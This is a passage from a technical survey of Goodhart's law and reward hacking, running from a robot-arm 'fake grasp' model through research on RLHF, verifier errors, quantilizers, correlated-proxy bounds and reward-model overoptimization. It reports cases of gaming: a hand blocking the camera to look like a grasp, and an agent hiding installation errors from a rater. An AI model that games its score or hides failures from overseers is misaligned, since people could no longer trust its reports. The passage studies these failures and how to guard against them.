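A graded score that favors fakes has the same effect as a cost advantage. If the search weights each approved state by $e^{b \times \text{score}}$, a fake that scores eight points higher than a genuine grasp gives the numbers in the middle column of the table. When both score and cost matter, the differences add. A fake that costs three units more but scores five points higher has a net advantage of two and reaches even odds at $b = 4.6$.

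The ideal solution to the usual RLHF objective uses the same form of weighting. As Beirami and colleagues and Dymetman both explain, it weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The strength $b$ in the worked model is therefore $1/\beta$, and weakening the KL penalty corresponds to moving down the table.

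Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use nearly the same model to study automated judges. It has one good output and a set of bad ones, which together have a small base probability $\epsilon$ and which the judge overrates by a margin $\gamma$. In their notation $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization and not the price of moving. Bad outputs reach even odds when

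$$\beta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,001 and $\gamma$ at 8, this gives 1.15 again.

Their analysis also shows that such a judge looks accurate before the search. Bad outputs have a true value one point below good ones, so the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$. For these numbers that is about 0.008, which most people would consider excellent, yet at a strength of 2 a search using this judge returns a bad output 99.9% of the time. The effect also appeared in a test on trivia questions, where weighting a language model's answers by a judge that gave higher scores to agreement raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%.

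### Adding a check

Suppose the robot gets a second camera that catches 99.9% of fakes and passes every genuine grasp. Approved fakes are now a thousand times rarer, arising once in a billion draws. The safe window runs from 100 to 1,000,000,000 draws and is 23.3 bits wide, about ten bits wider than before, because $\log_2 1{,}000$ is about ten. If the search takes the movement that needs the least effort out of a million, the chance of a fake falls from 63% to 0.1%, but it returns to 63% if the search draws a billion movements.

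The check has a similar effect when the search has a gradual preference for outcomes that are easier to produce. At $b = 2$ the check lowers the fake share from 99.9% to 47%, but at $b = 3$ the share is above 99.9% again, even with the check. The check shifts the starting point of the line by a fixed amount without changing its slope.

The remaining fakes are the ones that get past both cameras, so running the second camera again will not catch any of them. A third camera widens the window by another ten bits only if it catches 99.9% of the fakes that got past the second, which it probably won't do if it stands right beside the second. A check that mistakenly rejects half of the genuine outcomes narrows the window by only one bit.

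A check can do more than this if it also makes faking harder. Suppose that a hand can still fool both cameras, but only with a movement that takes 12 units of effort, while a genuine grasp takes 10. Fakes are then both rarer and harder to produce than genuine grasps, so stronger optimization selects fewer of them. It therefore matters a great deal how much effort the few fakes that pass a check take, which the catch rate alone does not measure.

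To design a check, people first need examples of fakes, but they would have to inspect about 10,000 ordinary approved movements to expect to find one. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest labeling outputs that a model optimized against the current judge would produce, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. In the trivia test, this method took about 450 draws to collect all 116 possible answers, half of them wrong, while drawing from the original model took more than 14,000.

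### Possible fakes and reachable fakes

The formula for a gradual preference covers all states, but a real search can only choose among the states it has drawn, so it may never find a fake that an ideal optimizer would favor. At $b = 2$ the formula gives a fake share of 99.9%. If a search draws 1,000 movements and applies the same weights to them, however, there is only a 0.1% chance that the sample contains a fake.

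*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) draws this distinction for language models. Such a model normally gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of words, so in a strict sense every fake is already a possible output. But many are so improbable that no practical amount of sampling would produce them. If fakes in the robot model had a base probability of $10^{-30}$, the chance of finding one in a million draws would be about $10^{-24}$.

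The result also depends on whether the judge overrates rare or common outputs. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities range from 50% down to 0.5% and whose average true value is 0.31. When the score overrates the two rarest outputs, which are poor, best-of-$n$ sampling first raises the average true value to about 0.68, at eight samples, and then lowers it towards 0.10 as the rarest output is selected more often. When the score instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the average true value falls from the start. The robot model describes only the first situation, because its fakes are rare.

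Wahi also shows that moving further from the base distribution does not always mean more exploitation. In a second example, three outputs are equally likely and a faulty score overrates one of them. Shifting a lot of probability away from the overrated output makes the error less important, with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, while shifting a little towards it makes the error worse, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. KL divergence measures how much a search has changed the distribution of outputs, but not whether the change favours fakes.

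### When training changes what the system produces

So far, every draw has come from the same base distribution, so finding one fake does not make another more likely. Training on what the search finds raises the chance of further fakes, because it changes the distribution that later draws come from.

If a model learns to produce only approved movements, in their original proportions, the share of fakes among approved movements stays the same, but about one in 10,000 of all the movements it produces is now a fake, compared with one in a million before. The chance that the lowest-effort movement out of 1,000 is a fake rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. The window is as wide as before, but it now runs from a single draw to 10,000. Wahi raises the same concern about systems that combine methods, because an earlier step can make a flaw more common and a later selection step can amplify it.

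Weak preferences also accumulate over rounds of training. Weighting by $e^{-0.1 \times \text{cost}}$ multiplies the odds of a fake by only 2.2 when the cost difference is 8. If a model learns to reproduce the weighted distribution and the trainers apply the same weighting to its new outputs, the exponents add. Twenty such rounds are equivalent to one round at $b = 2$, which gives a fake share of 99.9%. In practice each round uses a limited sample, so the model generally has to produce a fake before training can reinforce it. But 1,000 rounds of 1,000 draws make a million draws, and even at the original base rate there is a 63% chance that they include at least one fake.

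Training can also favor one kind of approved state when the judge gives only a yes or no and nobody has set a cost. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where the abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, study training against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In their simplest example, a model chooses between a correct answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer, and training increases the total probability of acceptance, $p$, by following its gradient. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted wrong one, the logarithm of the odds $p_H/p_G$ changes at the rate

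$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

This simple kind of training reinforces each accepted answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the more common answers become more common still relative to the others. In the robot model, genuine grasps start out far more common than fakes. By the time the judge approves 99% of movements, training would have reduced the share of fakes from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. If fakes had started out more common than grasps, the same process would have favored them.

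When a model's answers share parameters, correctness can fall during training even if most accepted answers are correct at the start. Moya and colleagues trained simple simulated models in which wrong answers initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved at 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. This is partly because a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of accepted wrong answers even more. In a small language model, the checker ended up accepting 99.4% of answers when only 2.2% were correct.

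Some accepted outputs are also easier for a model to learn than others, which can bias training toward them even though the judge accepts them all. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that a checker accepts if the first and last symbols match. The model could use only the middle symbol to choose the last one, so it could not reproduce the full variety of accepted sequences. Under strong pressure, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine accepted sequences, which repeated the same symbol three times. The example contained no fakes, but the same mechanism would apply to them. If one simple trick fools the judge every time, while genuine success needs a different solution for each case, the trick may be easier to learn. Training on only a yes-or-no label would then behave like a search that prefers states that are easier to reach.

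## What has been proved about optimizing an imperfect score

The worked model treats fakes as a separate kind of state whose frequency and harm are known. Theorems about Goodhart's law make less specific assumptions. Some give conditions under which optimizing a score fails, and others put an upper bound on the damage that optimizing it can do.

### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds, which Garrabrant had set out in an earlier essay.

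| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | The top-rated grasp is good, but less good than its rating |
| Extremal | Selection reaches states where the usual relation between score and goal does not hold | The cheapest approved movement is an empty hand in front of the camera |
| Causal | Someone changes the score by a route that bypasses the goal | An operator edits the clips so that they show grasps |
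| Adversarial | An agent with other goals takes advantage of the selection | A contractor whose pay depends on approved clips learns where to put the hand |

Regressional Goodhart, which includes the optimizer's curse, occurs with every inexact score. Its effect is usually mild, because the state with the highest score is often still the best choice for someone who knows only the scores. With extremal Goodhart, the state with the highest score may be no good at all. Both can arise from just choosing among states, whereas causal Goodhart requires intervening in the system.

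### Where nobody has observed the correlation

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an early version of Garrabrant's essay, gives a simple case of the extremal kind. The proxy $U$ is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with each value equally likely. The true value $V$ equals $U$, except that it is 0 when $U$ is 1,000. The correlation between the two is 0.994. Someone who takes the highest $U$ of ten random draws has a 1% chance of getting 1,000, the worthless number. With 10,000 draws, the chance is above 99.99%.

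A more realistic example in the same essay starts with two correlated normal quantities, where the highest proxy is the best choice, and then allows only points within a certain distance of the center. Suppose that both quantities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the limit is $U^2 + V^2 \le 25$. The limit excludes fewer than one point in 10,000, so it hardly changes the correlation, but it has a much larger effect near the edge.

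| Proxy $U$ | Highest possible $V$ | Average $V$ without the limit | Average $V$ with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Stronger selection brings more of the goal until the proxy reaches about 4. Beyond that, the limit allows less and less of the goal, and the point with the highest possible proxy is worth no more than an average point. It would take around 200 million draws, on average, to find one point with a proxy above 4.9, so a smaller search would probably not reveal the problem.

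Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal Goodhart, *model insufficiency* and *change in regime*. In model insufficiency, the relation between score and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned only a rough version of it. A straight line, for instance, may fit the observed range well and miss a curve that matters outside it. In a change in regime, the relation itself is different in the extreme region. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The blocked camera is also a change in regime, because the picture normally depends on where the object is but no longer does once the hand is in the way. More labels from the same judge can correct a rough model of the judge's verdicts, but not errors in the verdicts themselves.

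Fakes fit this pattern even when the label is a plain yes. The judge approves about 1% of movements, so a yes is not an extreme score, but a yes combined with very low effort is extreme. Suppose again that a genuine grasp takes 10 units of energy and a fake takes 2. Someone who inspects 1,000 ordinary approved movements has a 90% chance of seeing only genuine grasps, all of which take 10 units. This is good evidence that approved movements are usually grasps, but it is no evidence about approved movements that take 2 units, which are the ones a search for the lowest-energy approved movement finds.

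The case is adversarial when another agent anticipates the selection and uses it for its own ends. The designer of a siren world is such an agent, unlike the robot hand. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a programmer who is paid by lines of code and writes a script to generate useless ones. An adversary only has to break the correlation among the highest-scoring states, because selection keeps those. The frequency of fakes under ordinary conditions is then a poor guide. If a contractor deliberately fakes one movement in 100, fakes are as common as genuine grasps, and the safe window disappears.

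### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the sum of true value and error, $U = V + X$. Whether optimizing $U$ also raises $V$ depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, as with financial returns. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

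Suppose that the score is heavy-tailed under the base model because of its errors. Then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some change to the model reaches the target within the budget. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Since the added probability goes to values above $t$, the average rises by at least about $c$. The cost in KL divergence is at most roughly

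$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, let the chance of an error above $t$ be $1/t^3$, and let $c$ be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the average error rises by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, shifting the whole distribution raises the average by 15 with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is more than 100 nats.

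If the true value is light-tailed, a model with a tiny KL divergence from the base model can barely improve it. The average score can then grow without limit while the average value stays close to that of the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the theorem shows only that the average value barely improves, not that it falls. The theorem also proves only that such models exist, and training might not find one.

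They prove a much more favorable result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value with no upper limit. As the KL penalty weakens, the average true value then rises without limit. Normal distributions show why. The ideal solution weights each output by

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

and if $V$ and $X$ are independent, the weighting by error leaves the distribution of value alone. If the error has four times the variance of the value, four fifths of the gain in score is error, but the value still rises steadily. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same division between heavy and light tails holds for a search that keeps only outputs above a score threshold.

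For fakes, the important point is that KL divergence depends on how rare a state is and not on how much the score overrates it. Moving a share $\alpha$ of all probability onto fakes with a base frequency of $f$ costs

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{f} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-f}.$$

In the worked model, where fakes are one in a million outputs, moving 1% of the probability onto them takes about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, and moving all of it takes 13.8. If the score overrates each fake by 1,000 points, the 1% shift raises the average score by ten points. If it overrates each fake by a million points, the same shift raises the average by 10,000. A yes-or-no label prevents such gains because no fake can get more than a yes. But it does not prevent fakes, which can still make up about 9.5% of outputs under a limit of one nat.

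Kwa and colleagues also tested whether scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, called Starling, has 7 billion. The small model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, and so were Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

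Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it: the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. Producing this sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The tests found no way to exploit the reward models while staying close to the chat model, though the search covered only a small part of all possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

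A more serious weakness of the favorable theorem is that it assumes errors are independent of value, which is probably false. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When it is between −1 and 1, the score has an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and outside that range the score is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and, for every true value, zero on average. But a score of 10 without error requires a true value ten standard deviations above the mean, while an outcome with a true value of 1 can get the same score with an error of only 4.5 standard deviations. Almost everything with a very high score therefore has an ordinary true value. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. It should be 1, because the true values of the selected outcomes concentrate at the top of the range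 from −1 to 1, but with either limit the average stops rising as selection gets stronger.

If the errors had been just as large for excellent outcomes, the value would have kept rising. Making the score more accurate for the best outcomes made optimization worse, because it removed the errors that happened to raise their scores above those of worse outcomes.

Convincing fakes are an extreme case of the judge's error depending on true quality, because the error is large precisely when the quality is missing. The favorable theorem assumes the two are independent, so it does not cover convincing fakes. The theorem about heavy tails does not need that assumption. Dependence could also explain why true quality declines in experiments with small reward models, even if their errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well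 as it has.

### Why true reward can turn down

Optimizing a proxy can raise true reward at first and lower it later, even when neither reward contains noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this with geometry. It describes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Proxy and true reward therefore each have one fixed direction in which they rise fastest, and the angle between these directions measures how much they disagree. The sets of frequencies that policies can produce form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions.

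Suppose a walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points northeast. In open country, every 100 meters walked gains 71 meters of north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs east-southeast, and can get further northeast only by following it in that direction. Every 100 meters along the wall gains 38 meters towards the northeast but loses 38 meters of north. Training towards a proxy works in roughly the same way. Inside the polytope, it improves the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Each time training reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

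The robot reaches one such face when nearly every movement is already an efficient grasp. If the proxy rewards approval and low effort, the only large gain left may come from replacing grasps with movements that block the view.

To measure how often such reversals happen, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, on proxies that blended two random reward functions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that a decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

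They also prove that a stopping rule avoids the decline. The user supplies an angle $\theta$ that is at least as large as the angle between proxy and true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the gain in the best possible direction. The reason is that a step at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction is at most $\varphi + \theta$ from the true one. It cannot reduce the true reward while $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

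$$\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta.$$

The walker's angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71%, and the walker stops at the wall, where the rate is only 38%.

The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. If the angle is set too small, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. To account for convincing fakes, those experts would need to see something the original judge did not. It would not help if the fakes were rare, because the angle does not weight states by how often they ordinarily occur.

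### Raters who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the case where the model has full information and the rater doesn't. The rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever log has the higher expected total reward under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. When each state always produces the same observation, RLHF therefore trains the model to maximize how good its behavior looks to the rater, even if this makes the behavior worse.

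Two kinds of failure can follow. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy looks better than a reference policy, and the rater overestimates it by more on average. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the policy by less than the reference policy, but the policy's true return is lower because it has sacrificed too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

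They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The reason is simple bookkeeping:

$$\text{apparent return} = \text{true return} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}.$$

If the apparent return is higher and the true return is lower, then either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down.

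Their main example is an AI agent that installs software for a user. It has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install a toolkit called CUDA, or try to do so with a command that hides error messages. Stopping gives a total return of 1, and a successful installation gives 11. A visible failure gives −4, and a hidden failure gives $-4-r$, where $r$ is the extra harm from hiding it. The rater sees the same log after a hidden failure as after an honest decision to stop. Let $p_H$ be the rater's suspicion, that is, the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The log then looks as if it is worth

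$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when this value is above −4, which is true when $p_H < 5/(5+r)$. If $r$ is 1, hiding looks better unless the rater is at least 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The next table assumes that installation succeeds half the time and that the rater's suspicion is 50%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Return as it looks to the rater |
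|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A hidden failure looks to the human evaluator like an honest decision to stop. If the evaluator's suspicion rises to 90%, they value hiding at only 3.3, and the agent learns to show errors.

But more suspicion is not always better. If installation succeeds only 10% of the time, stopping is the best choice. A rater with 90% suspicion assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped, because it looks like a hidden failure. Trying to install with errors visible has a true average return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. The agent therefore learns a behavior called overjustification, in which it attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it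 is not hiding anything.

The problem would go away if the rater knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about it. The average return the rater perceives would then equal the true average return. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The rater's beliefs would have to change during training whenever the agent's behavior did.

A more practical idea is to build the rater's limited view into the learning method, but this may leave the goal ambiguous even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the rater's beliefs. Two accounts of what the rater wants produce identical feedback if the average difference between them, under the rater's beliefs, is the same for every possible observation. Apart from an added constant, feedback determines the goal if and only if no two accounts that a reward function could produce are related in this way. In the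 CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned on error hiding, so the feedback reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success. A learner could assign a huge value to success with error hiding and a correspondingly low value to success without it, without contradicting the data.

In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, but a version that modeled the rater's view found it in three. In the fourth, that version still hid errors because the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in theory in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake about the goal. Those beliefs are much harder to specify for a real person and a complicated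 task than for a simulated rater with a short log.

### Quantilizers

Some methods limit how strongly a flawed score is optimized instead of trying to correct it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the method, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market that does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks at random from those actions according to their base probabilities.

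A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a fraction $f$ of the base distribution is fakes, the chance of choosing a fake is therefore at most $f/q$, which is 0.1% when fakes are one in a million and $q$ is one in 1,000. Taking the top-ranked approved movement out of ten million almost always gives a fake, but a quantilizer with this $q$ gives one at most 0.1% of the time, even if it has enough computing power to rank every possible movement. The same reasoning limits other kinds of harm. As long as harm cannot be negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, however badly the score describes the goal.

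Taylor also proved, as *When to use quantilization* explains, that quantilizing gets the highest average score of all methods with the same cap on how much more likely any action may become. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, someone cannot improve on a quantilizer if all they know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps its expected value within a certain limit.

The drawback is that a quantilizer rarely finds anything the base distribution rarely produces. If good outcomes have a base frequency of $g$, then $q$ must be about $g$ or smaller for most choices to be good. The limit on the frequency of fakes is then $f/g$ at best. This is one in 10,000 for the robot arm, but if good solutions are as rare as fakes, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. How much optimization is safe therefore depends on the same ratio as the width of the safe window.

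Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. A thousand independent choices, each with a 0.1% chance of a fake, have a 63% chance of including at least one. *Explained simply quantilizers* also warns about connected choices. Suppose a harmful trading strategy requires a particular trade on each of ten days. If a quantilizer picks from the top tenth every day, each trade can become ten times as likely, and the whole sequence ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing over whole ten-day plans avoids this multiplication but requires a base distribution over plans.

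### Bounds for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose proxies in practice. For example, the designer of a traffic system might use average speed as a stand-in for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The paper calls a score a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than under the base policy.

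Assuming that the score correlates with the true objective under the base policy is much weaker than assuming a limit on how wrong the score can be in any state. They found that in many realistic cases proxy scores are very wrong in some states, so a guarantee based on such a limit does not apply. A correlation allows these errors as long as the base policy rarely or never reaches those states.

Their remedy is a penalty for departing from the base policy, measured by the *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence takes the ratio of each state's new frequency to its old one, subtracts one, squares the result, and averages this over the base policy's behavior. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability onto fakes with base frequency $f$ gives a divergence of about $\alpha^2/f$. If the base frequency is one in a million, moving 1% of the probability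 gives 100 and moving all of it gives a million, whereas the KL divergence goes only from 0.08 to 13.8. The chi-squared divergence is therefore large even when only a small share of the probability moves onto very rare states, which is the kind of shift the heavy-tail theorem relies on.

The $\chi^2$ divergence also matches what a correlation can guarantee. If we measure errors in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, the score of a state that occurs one time in a million can be wrong by at most 1,000 units, since a larger error would by itself push the standard deviation above one. Moving 1% of the probability to that state therefore does at most ten units of damage. The $\chi^2$ divergence of this shift is about 100, and its square root is the same ten units. In the same way, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ limits the damage from any other shift.

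Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in how often a policy reaches each state, while ordinary RLHF penalizes changes in how it chooses actions. A single unusual action can keep a policy in an unusual state for a long time, as when a robot moves its hand in front of the camera once and leaves it there. The researchers tested their method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and on RLHF. In every test, penalizing changes in state visits gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions, and chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence.

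Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They prove that a policy's improvement over the base policy is at least

$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2},$$

where $P$ is the policy's average proxy reward. Both rewards are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.

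For the robot arm, the correlation between approval and a genuine grasp is about 0.99995. If a policy wins approval every time, with 99% genuine grasps and 1% fakes, the bound guarantees a success rate of 99%, which is the policy's true rate. For a policy that produces only fakes, the bound guarantees nothing. If the designers can assume a correlation of only 0.99, the guarantee for the policy with 1% fakes falls to 85%. A correlation of 0.99 would mean that about 2% of ordinary approved movements are fakes. A reliable check of 1,000 approved movements could rule that out, but it could not establish that the rate is as low as one in 10,000. Designers without any reliable check would have to guess the correlation.

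Neither method guarantees anything about states that the base policy never visits, because a correlation over visited states places no limit on the true reward elsewhere. The penalty for entering unvisited states is infinite in theory, but in practice it depends on a separate network's estimate of how unusual each state is. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered such states because that network had too little training. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem. Like a KL penalty, this one penalizes reaching a rare success as much as reaching an equally rare fake.

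In their experiments on the same four tasks and a small grid world, the new method generally had the best worst-case results. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features shows which features a policy is most likely to exploit. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training. Both versions need a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return ($r = 0.3$ for traffic and $r = 0.9$ for blood sugar).

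## Controlled experiments in which the truth is known

The theorems about Goodhart's law assume a particular difference between the score and the goal. Experiments can measure the difference, but this is hard with a human judge, because counting the fakes that fooled the judge takes a better judge. Many researchers therefore replace the human with an imperfect checker, such as a small reward model or a few software tests. They optimize a system against this checker and score the same outputs with a better measure that doesn't influence the optimization. For the robot hand, this would mean training on pictures from one camera while a pressure sensor in the palm records whether the hand is holding anything.

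If the checker's score rises while the hidden measure falls, the optimization has moved towards outputs that the checker overrates. Researchers can then change one property of the checker, keep everything else the same, and see whether the problem goes away. But these experiments do not show how often people would make the same errors as the checker. People overlook different things, and they may become suspicious when they see the same trick again, whereas a fixed program accepts the same wrong output every time.

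### A large reward model in place of human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this *gold* reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimized a language model's answers against these smaller models.

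At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score. With more optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the best of 32 answers has the highest gold score, the formula implies that the best of about 59,000 is no better than an unselected answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing the results of searches of up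 to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less under strong optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty.

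Normally distributed errors that are independent of true quality would not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the small reward model may learn to favor length, and optimization may then produce answers that are much too long. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not distinguish it from others.

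The design also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. The gold reward model had learned from human ratings, so an answer that fools human raters could also get a high gold score.

More labels help, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The improvement at this peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm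 fits the data almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), while a straight line fits badly (0.571). The pattern was similar when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about any others. Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. Then no use of the comparisons can improve the average answer by more than

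$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}.$$

This has the same form as the highest of many normal draws, because even a perfect ranking only lets someone pick the best of the answers compared. The model also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Padded explanations and an exact measure

A gold reward model can itself be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the truth. The task is to explain why an access policy, a list of rules, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool requested, the user's role and any earlier violations, and a program can check all 124,416 possible combinations.

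For each decision, the program lists every *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the values of the other features, and that stops doing so if any feature is removed. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains the decision and cites features. Its true score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall $R$, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers:

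$$\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose that three features settle a decision and are its only minimal reason. An explanation that cites just these three scores 1. One that cites them along with five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and scores only 0.55.

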